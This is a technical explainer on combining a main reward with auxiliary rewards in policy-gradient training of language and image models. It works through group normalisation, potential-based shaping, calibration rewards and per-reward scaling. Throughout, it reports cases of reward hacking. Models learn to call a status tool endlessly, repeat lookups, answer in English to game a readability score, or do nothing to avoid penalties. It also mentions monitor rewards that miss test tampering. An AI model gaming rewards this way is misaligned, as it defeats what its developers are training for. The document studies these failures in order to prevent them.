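# Adding a Second Reward to Policy-Gradient Training of Generative Models

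## What a second reward does to a policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model produces an output, a program or another model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language and image generators use it after the model has learned from large collections of text or pictures, mostly to improve qualities that can be scored, such as whether math answers are correct, whether code passes its tests, and whether people prefer the replies.

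The main reward is the score for the task itself. Developers often add a second, auxiliary reward because they usually want more than a correct answer, such as one that is short, follows a fixed format, or is reached by sound steps. Training then optimizes the sum of the two rewards, and adding them can cause many problems.

### From rollout to update

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program samples one token from these probabilities. A complete output sampled this way is called a rollout. For an agent, which acts over several turns with tools, the rollout is the whole episode. In an image generator that works by removing noise, the denoising steps take the place of the tokens.

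A reward by itself gives no direction. A score of 0.6 is good news on a prompt where the model usually gets 0.3 and bad news where it usually gets 0.9. The procedure therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect, and the difference is the advantage. It says how far to make an output or token more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the update:

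$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x_k)$$

The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. For the $k$-th of the $N$ sampled tokens, $y_k$ is the token and $x_k$ is the prompt plus the text written before it. The factor with the logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make this token more probable. The advantage $A_k$ sets the sign and size of the move, and the sum divided by $N$ is the average over all the sampled tokens. Methods that use this kind of update are called policy-gradient methods. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

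The reward enters this formula only through the advantage. If the method gives each rollout a single advantage, two rollouts for the same prompt with the same total reward get the same weight in the update, whether the reward came from correctness or formatting.

Two methods recur in this subject, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), proposed by Schulman and colleagues, trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward still to come at each point, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages. PPO also computes the ratio of each token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated the rollouts. Once that ratio has moved past $1-\varepsilon$ or $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, the token contributes nothing further to the update ($\varepsilon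 = 0.2$ is a common value). *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) explains that this "clipping" restrains each update without strictly bounding it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value network, typically a model about as large as the policy. It samples $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

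$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is group normalisation, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version, every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. If all the rewards in a group are equal, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes to the update only through any separate penalty.

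### Adding a term to a group of four

The simplest way to bring in a second reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{main}} + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how many points of main reward one point of auxiliary reward is worth. Suppose a model produces four answers to one question. Three are correct and get a main reward of 1, and the fourth is wrong and gets 0. The developer wants shorter answers, so the auxiliary reward is minus the answer's length in thousands of tokens. The last three columns give each answer's total reward minus the group mean.

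| Rollout | Answer | Tokens | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 300 | +0.25 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| B | correct | 400 | +0.25 | +0.275 | +0.325 |
| C | correct | 900 | +0.25 | −0.225 | −1.175 |
| D | wrong | 100 | −0.75 | −0.425 | +0.225 |

Without the length term, the update raises the probability of all three correct answers equally. At λ = 1, it lowers the probability of C, a correct answer. At λ = 3, it also raises the probability of D, a wrong answer, because D is short. The update begins to lower C's probability when λ exceeds about 0.53 and to raise D's when λ exceeds about 2.3. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of these updates but not their signs. When there are two rewards, it also affects how much each one counts.

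C's total at λ = 1 is still positive, at 0.1, but its probability falls because the group's average is higher. An added term's effect on an output therefore depends on the other outputs in the group, and a developer cannot predict it from the reward function alone. The format reward cancels out if all four rollouts earn the same amount. If all four are correct, the main reward cancels out, and the length term alone determines the direction of the update, however small its weight.

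Restricting the bonus for brevity to correct answers does not remove the problem. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model named Metis-1.6, analyses a rule under which a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct one earns $1-\lambda$ and a wrong one earns 0. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers in the group and $q$ the share of those that are short. Every long correct answer then has a negative advantage exactly when

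$$p > \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}$$

The right-hand side is the value of $p$ at which the group's mean reward equals $1-\lambda$, the reward of a long correct answer. With λ = 0.5 and half of the correct answers counting as short, the threshold is two thirds, or about 11 correct answers out of 16. The same rule with the same weight favours long correct answers below this threshold and suppresses them above it. As a model improves during training, more of its prompts will exceed the threshold, so a setting that looked harmless in the first hundred steps may become harmful later.

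### What developers add, and why

A length penalty is perhaps the simplest example of a second reward. Long outputs use more computing time and tire the reader. *Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, scores correctness between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty for long answers. The penalty is zero up to twice the length of the reference answer, then rises linearly to a maximum of 0.5 at four times the reference length. Because of this cap, a fully correct answer keeps at least half of its reward however long it is.

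Format rewards make outputs easier to process. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained R1-Zero on an accuracy reward and a format reward of equal weight. The model earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, which separated it from the answer. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a readability term, the proportion of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss of performance. Style rewards work the same way, though the score usually has to come from a learned model.

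A process reward scores intermediate steps or turns. It is meant to identify which steps went wrong, which a reward for the final answer cannot do. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a separate model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. The advantage therefore depends on the number of remaining steps as well as their quality.

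*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies calibration rewards, which favour a model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. A reward for correctness alone does not encourage the model to express doubt, because a confident guess and a hesitant one get the same reward.

Developers can also turn a monitor's verdict into a reward. A monitor is a model that checks a rollout, sometimes including its reasoning, for signs of unwanted behaviour such as tampering with tests. Unwanted behaviour that the monitor misses gets the same reward as good behaviour, so this term needs more care than any other on the list.

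The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, unlike an added reward that scores the output. The reference model is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and the penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' token probabilities. It is meant to keep the text fluent and the policy near outputs that the reward model can score reliably. Depending on the method, it is part of the reward or the training loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many training setups for reasoning models now omit it.

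### End tokens, length limits and truncation

A language model's vocabulary includes an end token, and the output ends when the program draws it. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on process rewards, points out that the end token has some probability at every position and that those probabilities control the length of the model's outputs. For example, if the probability were 1 in 500 at every position, outputs would average 500 tokens and about 0.03% would run past 4,000. If it were 1 in 5,000, about 45% would. In real models, the end token is most likely where an answer looks finished, but an update that makes it less likely there lengthens outputs in the same way.

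Developers limit the number of tokens in an output, or the number of turns an agent can take, because generation could otherwise continue forever. The limit was 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* and 32,768 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*. A rollout that reaches the limit without finishing is truncated, or cut off, so it contains no end token. If a truncated rollout gets a positive advantage, the update raises the probability of continuing at every position in it.

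Scoring truncated rollouts is therefore part of the reward design. A learned reward model can return erratic scores on unfinished text, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends scoring only outputs that reach the end token and penalising the rest. *Cliff* counts an overlong rollout as wrong. The rule must also cover the auxiliary reward, because a rollout that never finishes may have collected format points or step scores long before it was cut off.

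### Collapse, degenerate outputs and reward hacking

Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of task performance during training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which deals with training for shorter reasoning, counts a run as collapsed when the mean length of its reasoning falls below a task-specific limit (500 tokens for one set of mathematics problems) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. This criterion suits length rewards but would miss a model that had started to ramble endlessly.

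Other authors watch the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy also falls in healthy training, as a model settles on what works, so *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long research tasks, diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling while the main reward plateaus.

Degenerate outputs, such as text that never ends, a phrase repeated up to the length limit, or an empty answer, are defective whatever their score. They can be a small share of the model's outputs, so average accuracy may hold steady while one rollout in fifty runs to the length limit.

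Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the purpose for which developers set it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise for pairs of reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies with

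$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is an improvement by one measure and a loss by the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the robot's reward, and loses by 1 to 2 on the owner's. They also prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a pair escapes hackability only if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every reward is hackable in this sense, so the label cannot settle whether a given run went wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable test, which counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below that of a chosen base policy.

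With two rewards, developers also have to distinguish reward hacking from an intended tradeoff. If they chose λ to allow a small loss of accuracy in exchange for much shorter answers, that loss is not a hack. DeepSeek-AI made a similar tradeoff with its language term.

A hacked run can look healthy, with a climbing reward, updates of ordinary size and well-formed outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that hacking in large models rarely looks like total failure at the task. Collapse, by contrast, can happen even when the reward measures exactly what the developers want. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement learning, traces collapses to clipping that holds back unlikely tokens, to groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, and to a learning rate that stays too high for too long.

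*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one failure of each kind in the same project. In the fourth round of training, the internal reward reached its highest level while scores on outside agent tasks fell by more than half. In the fifth, one oversized update made the rollouts in each group nearly identical, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. The internal reward was at its lowest in that round.

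One failure can also lead to another. In the table above, training at λ = 3 favours short answers over correct ones. If training continued this way, the combined reward would rise as answers shrank towards nothing, and the run would be hacked, degenerate and collapsed at once.

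## Testing whether the added term can be earned without doing the task

In the group of four above, the wrong answer had the best brevity score because leaving out the work makes an answer shorter. A developer can find such problems before training by looking for the easiest way for the current model to earn the added term, then checking whether that behaviour also serves the main reward. The model's current behaviour matters because policy-gradient training can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces occasionally. For a brevity bonus, the easiest behaviour is an empty answer. For a format reward, it is a guess inside the right tags, and for a reward on each reasoning step, it is a long series of trivial steps.

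Most added terms can be exploited in this way, so the developer should compare the exploit's total reward, counting both terms, with the total a real attempt earns at the model's present success rate. A model that solves one problem in ten averages 0.1 points of main reward per attempt. If giving up earns 0.2 more from the added term than trying does, giving up has the higher total, even though 0.2 looks small next to the full point for a correct answer.

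### A bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which set out to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. It used shaping, a ​method from behavioural psychology that gives small rewards for partial progress. As the story is usually told, an early version of the reward function rewarded moving towards the goal but did not penalise moving away from it, so the bicycle rode in circles.

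A loop of three places is enough to reproduce the problem. The rider starts at Far and moves to Mid, then Near. From Near it can either go to the goal, which gives a main reward of 5 and ends the episode, or continue round the loop to Far. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. A naive progress reward gives 1 for the step to Mid, 1 for the step to Near and 0 for the step back to Far.

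Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a different kind of term, now known as potential-based shaping. The developer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then pays

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 0 at Far, 1 at Mid, 2 at Near and 0 once the episode is over.

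| Step | Main reward | Progress reward | Potential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far → Mid | 0 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Mid → Near | 0 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Near → Far | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Near → goal | +5 | 0 | −2.0 |

With the progress reward, circling forever is worth (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9³), or about 7.01. Riding to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95. Circling is therefore the best policy, although it earns no main reward. With the potential term, a lap is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0, and riding to the goal is worth 4.05, the same as under the main reward alone.

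This works for any potential, because the terms cancel when they are added up along an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The added term adds each state's potential to the reward on arrival and subtracts it on departure. If the episode ends at potential 0, or runs forever with bounded potentials, these terms sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved.

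This holds only if the potential is 0 at the end of the episode. If a turn limit stopped the rider at Near after two steps and the potential there were not reset to 0, the rider would earn 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. A developer who shapes the rewards of a language-model agent therefore needs to set the final potential to 0 in truncated rollouts too.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the optimal policy, but a real training run stops well short of the optimum, after some hundreds of clipped updates on sampled rollouts. During those updates, the potential affects which outputs become more likely, so a badly chosen potential can impede learning for the entire run without contradicting the theorem.

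A potential term can also have no effect in basic GRPO, which gives each rollout a single advantage. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so a correctly built potential term adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The term can affect training only when each step has its own advantage. Even then, normalising the step rewards before summing them breaks the cancellation, because it adds a constant to every step that accumulates with length.

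Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, put the limit well: the theorem certifies which added signals are safe and tells a developer little about which are useful. Their own account of usefulness starts from the spread of rewards within a group. In the notation used here,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}(R_{\text{main}})+\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(R_{\text{aux}})+2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(R_{\text{main}},R_{\text{aux}})$$

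When every rollout fails, the first and last terms are zero, and the model learns only if the added reward differs between rollouts. In software repair, an obvious added reward is the share of failing tests that the model fixes. Two thirds of the 48 bugs Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so this measure couldn't show partial progress on them. On the rest, a model with 30 billion parameters scored zero in all 156 rollouts. A developer can score the untrained model's rollouts this way in an afternoon.

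Theorem proving went better, because the rollouts got different distances. With a credit for each fall in the number of open goals, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 without it. Each setup had five runs, and one of the runs without the credit diverged. An earlier single run had shown a 2.4-fold speed-up, which reversed when Li and Shi repeated the same configuration. They call this credit a potential, but it matches the formula only if a rise in the number of open goals is penalized as much as a fall is rewarded. Otherwise a prover could collect credit by opening easy side goals and closing them again, as in the bicycle example.

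The theorem also doesn't help when the developer wants the second reward to change which policy is best. A length penalty, for example, is meant to favor a different policy from the one that correctness alone would favor, and rewriting the penalty as a difference of potentials would cancel that effect. The formula suits hints about how to do the main task, but most of the rewards described in the previous section are not hints.

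### Paying for an action

The guarantee covers an added reward only if all of it has the potential form. Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide decks with 14 tools. They defined the reward for each step as the change in the deck's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. They describe this as potential-based shaping, and the change in quality does have that form, with γ = 1, but the bonus does not. One of the tools, review_deck, reports on the deck without altering it and always succeeds. Calling it leaves the state unchanged, so the difference of potentials would be 0, but the model receives 0.01.

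After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of its decks and scored 0.724 out of 1, up from 70.8% and 0.544 before training. By step 300 it scored 0. It made two useful calls and then reviewed the deck for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000 it called review_deck on all 35 turns and produced no slides, collecting 0.01 per call for a sum of 0.35. Meanwhile, the average training reward had climbed from about −0.95 to about −0.1.

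The bonus may have mattered less than the penalties. In training, the model lost one point for a failed call and two for an unreadable one. If a new slide would raise the quality score by 0.1, an attempt has to succeed more than nine times in ten to earn more on average than a call that cannot fail. The highest training reward in the log is 0.000, which Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to successful reviews, so the model could have settled on reviewing just to avoid penalties. They also blame the missing KL penalty and the use of only two rollouts per group, where normalisation turns any difference in reward, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1. The single run cannot separate these causes. They suggest that future designs penalise calls to tools that only report status, or reward them less with each use.

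*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a model that answers questions about long videos. Before answering, the model can request more frames from part of the video or look up the frame number at a given time. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly learned to avoid these tools. Calling a tool risked a format error and a reward of zero, so it was safer to guess immediately in the right format.

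They then rewarded tool use directly, adding a bonus of 0.2 if the model looked up a frame number at least once, whatever its final answer. The model learned to look up the same moment several times, with meaningless text in between, and then guess. The check predicts the guess but not the repeated lookups, because the easiest way to earn the full bonus was to do one lookup and then guess.

In another version, He and colleagues rewarded extra turns, adding 0.2 for each turn beyond the first, up to 0.6. They ran it once with no condition and once with the bonus restricted to rollouts that ended in a correct answer, which is a form of gating. The average number of turns rose in both runs and then suddenly dropped, around step 270 without the condition and around step 170 with it. The reasoning also degenerated. In the unconditional run, the model copied its next action into the space for reasoning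 and then answered at random.

The condition rules out the easiest way to collect the bonus, since a wrong answer earns nothing. A model can still gain by padding, because a correct answer with three pointless extra turns gets 1.6 and a direct one gets 1. But the collapsed models were taking few turns and no longer collecting much of the bonus, so they had not settled on the behaviour it rewarded. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to the general difficulty of training over many turns, which the bonus made worse. The collapse came earlier under the condition, but this could be chance, since there is only one training curve for each version.

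In the end they kept the bonus for looking up a frame number but gave it only when the answer was correct. That avoided the collapse, but the model sometimes requested frames other than the ones its reasoning had named, and still got the bonus when its answer happened to be right. They added a rule-based filter that sets the whole reward to zero if the rollout repeats an identical call, ignores a frame number it has looked up, or departs from its stated plan. Requiring a correct answer was enough for one kind of bonus but not for the other, so a developer still has to check what a successful rollout can do to increase its reward.

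### Penalties and doing nothing

The easiest way for a model to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. Li and Shi tested this on theorem proving with a 30-billion-parameter model. They designed five reward signals, wrote down the easiest way to exploit each one in advance, and trained the model three times with each signal. One signal penalised every proof step that caused an error and gave no reward for finishing a proof. Success fell to about zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. When they added a reward for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached full success.

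Models did not exploit the three signals without a penalty in any run. One of these signals rewarded any valid proof step, so a model could in principle have collected the reward without completing a proof. Even when an exploit is possible, therefore, training may not find it in the time available. The check lists possible exploits to watch for, but a developer still has to look at the rollouts.

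Developers usually keep the main reward, so the runs with only a penalty may look artificial. However, the penalty also acts alone in any group where every rollout fails, and on hard tasks this can be most groups early in training. Li and Shi derive four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, such as a destructive command. A penalty for lack of progress makes stopping the safest choice.
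2. Keep the reward for the outcome, and let it drive the task.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good action, so that the model has something to move towards.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes produces the good action, if necessary by training on a few scripted demonstrations, and define it by a rule that is hard to game. They advise against a learned judge here.

They tested such a penalty on a benchmark of shell tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter model and five runs per condition. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model had not become passive. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. However, the model failed about nine tasks in ten even without the penalty, so its success rate had little room to fall, and the experiment cannot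 show that a stronger model would keep its success rate under the penalty.

The result was less favourable in airline customer service. Following generic rules, such as confirming before making a call, was only weakly related to whether the customer got the right booking, and the model learned to avoid the calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own policy removed this harm, but on average adding them did no better than using the outcome reward alone.

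These numbers should be treated with some caution because a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' spoken direction. One figure also lists three runs in its heading but five in its caption. The inaction result is safer to rely on than the exact sizes of the improvements, because it is easy to explain and agrees across its three runs.

### A calibration term that does not compete with correctness

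Some added terms pass the check by construction. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues present RLCR, which stands for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and states its confidence $q$, a number between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The squared part is the Brier score, a common measure of forecast quality. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination. If the calibration term is used alone, a model can easily get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that models trained purely for calibration may learn to do this.

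Their proof shows why the sum of the two terms is safe. Suppose that an answer is correct with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is the true probability, $q=p$. With $q=p$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. A deliberate error earns 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.09 on average.

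If the Brier term has weight λ, an honest answer has an expected reward of $p-\lambda p(1-p)$, which increases with $p$ over the whole range only if λ is at most 1. At λ = 2, the honest 30% answer gets 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and the deliberate error scores higher. RLCR uses λ = 1, the largest weight that avoids this problem.

The same argument works for other scoring rules. Let $S(q,c)$ be the penalty for stating confidence $q$ when the outcome is $c$, and suppose the rule is proper, which means that honest confidence minimises the expected penalty. As $p$ rises, the value of an honest answer changes at the rate

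$$1-\lambda\,\big[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\big]$$

The last line of the printed derivation omits the constant and has the wrong sign. The bracket is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong after stating confidence $p$. It is positive at low confidence, when being right is unexpected. For the Brier score it equals $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a weight of 1 is small enough.

For the logarithmic score, another standard rule, the bracket is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no positive weight is small enough for every $p$. At λ = 1, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of about −0.23, and a deliberate error earns more than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance. Lowering the weight to 0.1 limits the problem to answers with less than roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of being correct, which hardly matters in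 practice. At any positive weight, though, a model that states full confidence and is wrong still gets an infinite penalty.

The second half of the proof compares answers whose stated confidence already matches their chance of being correct, and models do not start out that way. If a model states 90% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, its expected reward is −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the untrained model was correct 39.7% of the time with a Brier score of 0.53, which gives an average reward of −0.13. At the start of training, the model would therefore have earned more reward by answering every question wrong with a confidence of 0, and the theorem does not rule out that training moves in that direction.

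In these experiments, the model did not learn to earn the added term without doing the task. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO, using 32 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with training on correctness alone. RLCR's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness alone. On mathematics, RLCR's accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9%, and its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26. The results do not include the spread across repeated runs, but with 1,000 HotpotQA questions, sampling alone could account for the 0.9-point gap in accuracy, while the gain in calibration is far too large to be explained that way.

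On subjects outside the training data, the model trained on HotpotQA was more accurate with the calibration term (56.2%) than without it (53.9%), but the model trained on mathematics was less accurate with it (50.9%, compared with 52.5%). Calibration improved in both cases, but the errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large.

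## Putting two rewards on a common scale

RLCR can use a weight of 1 because correctness and the Brier score both run from 0 to 1 and how to combine them follows from the theory. Most pairs of rewards have no natural relative weight. A length in tokens, a readability formula and a learned preference score come in different units, and even two scores between 0 and 1 can differ in how much they vary. Each reward's influence on the update depends on its weight and on how much the reward varies between rollouts for the same prompt, which the developer does not set.

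### The effective weight

Suppose the total reward is $R = R_1 + \dots + R_K$, where each $R_i$ already includes any weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) calculates how closely the GRPO advantage follows each $R_i$. Let $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma$ be the standard deviations of $R_i$ and $R$ across the rollouts, and let $X_i$ be the sum of $R_i$'s covariances with the other rewards. The covariance of two rewards is positive if they tend to be high in the same rollouts and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

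The advantage is $A = (R - \operatorname{mean}(R))/\sigma$. Subtracting the mean does not affect a covariance, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_i, R)}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma}$$

The advantage has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ therefore gives the correlation:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

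If the rewards are uncorrelated, this correlation reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.10, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring them gives each reward's share of the variance in the advantage, about 4% and 96%. Even with equal weights, the second reward almost entirely determines the advantage. A weight λ on the auxiliary reward multiplies its standard deviation, so its effective weight relative to the main reward is $\lambda\sigma_{\text{aux}}/\sigma_{\text{main}}$.

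This ratio changes during training. If a fraction $p$ of rollouts earn a pass-or-fail reward, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half of them pass and 0.22 when 95% do. If format compliance rises from 50% to 95% while accuracy stays at 50%, the effective weight of the format reward falls from 1 to 0.44, even if λ is fixed.

When every rollout in a group earns the format reward, that reward has an effective weight of zero. It adds the same amount to each rollout's total reward and to the group's mean, and it doesn't change the standard deviation, so it cancels out, as in the group of four.

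*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves this for a correct-or-wrong main reward and an auxiliary reward that has settled at a constant value. A high average auxiliary reward in the training log is therefore no evidence that it still affects the model.

If two rewards are negatively correlated, training on their sum can lower the one with the smaller standard deviation. The first reward's covariance with the sum is $\sigma_1^2 + \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where ρ is the correlation between the rewards. This is negative when ρ is below $-\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, which is −0.2 for standard deviations of 1 and 5. At ρ = −0.3, the advantage has a correlation of −0.10 with the first reward, so the update tends to favour outputs that score worse on it.

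Negative correlation also shrinks the shared denominator, because the variance of the total reward includes twice the covariance of the two rewards. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 give σ = 1.41. With ρ = −0.9, σ is only 0.45, so a given difference in total reward produces an advantage 3.2 times as large as when they are uncorrelated. The two rewards mostly cancel at that point, and what remains may be largely noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) gives this amplification as one reason why training on summed rewards can be unstable.

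Dividing by σ scales all of a group's advantages by the same factor, so it only changes how much the group counts relative to the other prompts in the batch. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that covariance reflects the scale of the rewards as well as how strongly they depend on each other. In its example, a large-scale reward is weakly correlated with two others but has a covariance of 0.1728 with each. Those two are strongly correlated with each other, yet their covariance is slightly lower, at 0.1707.

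### A translation model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested how unequal spread affects English-to-Japanese translation. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters (Sarashina, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2) on data from the 2021 to 2023 WMT translation contests and evaluated them on the 2024 data. The reward was the plain sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a human reference, and jReadability, an estimate of how easy a Japanese text is to read.

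On the 2024 data, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its BLEURT scores, depending on the kind of text, so equal weights may be less reasonable than the scores' similar ranges suggest. These figures measure variation across sentences, whereas GRPO compares rollouts for the same sentence, but readability also varied more than BLEURT throughout Sarashina's training.

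The table gives the results for Llama. The last column rates each model's translations against the base model's, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the base model set at 50%. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation.

| Llama, English to Japanese | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
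| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO greatly improved readability but made the translations worse. In one example, the GRPO-trained model was supposed to translate a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives into Japanese, but it wrote a simpler sentence in English. This scored 0.99 on the readability formula, because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. The model trained with MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, wrote a Japanese translation that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

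The English sentence has a total reward of 1.56 and the Japanese one 1.09, so the English sentence was the better output under the developers' reward. The fault is in the sum, and any method that maximises it well enough will find the same exploit. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but this does not help, since Ichihara and colleagues show that its correlations are the same as GRPO's.

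Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO on Japanese with all three models. On Chinese, where readability was scored by a learned model called TRank, Dr. GRPO did better with Qwen2.5 but worse with Llama. 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese after training with GRPO, and 70.7% were not after Dr. GRPO. The figure was 14.7% for the base model and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

Correcting the reward worked about as well as changing the normalisation. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share of non-Chinese output under GRPO fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred GRPO's translations to the base model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. MO-GRPO scored 74.0% with the penalty and 71.7% without it. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for translation, so the remaining gap between the methods may not mean much. Separate normalisation had the advantage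 of preventing most of the damage without anyone having to foresee the exploit.

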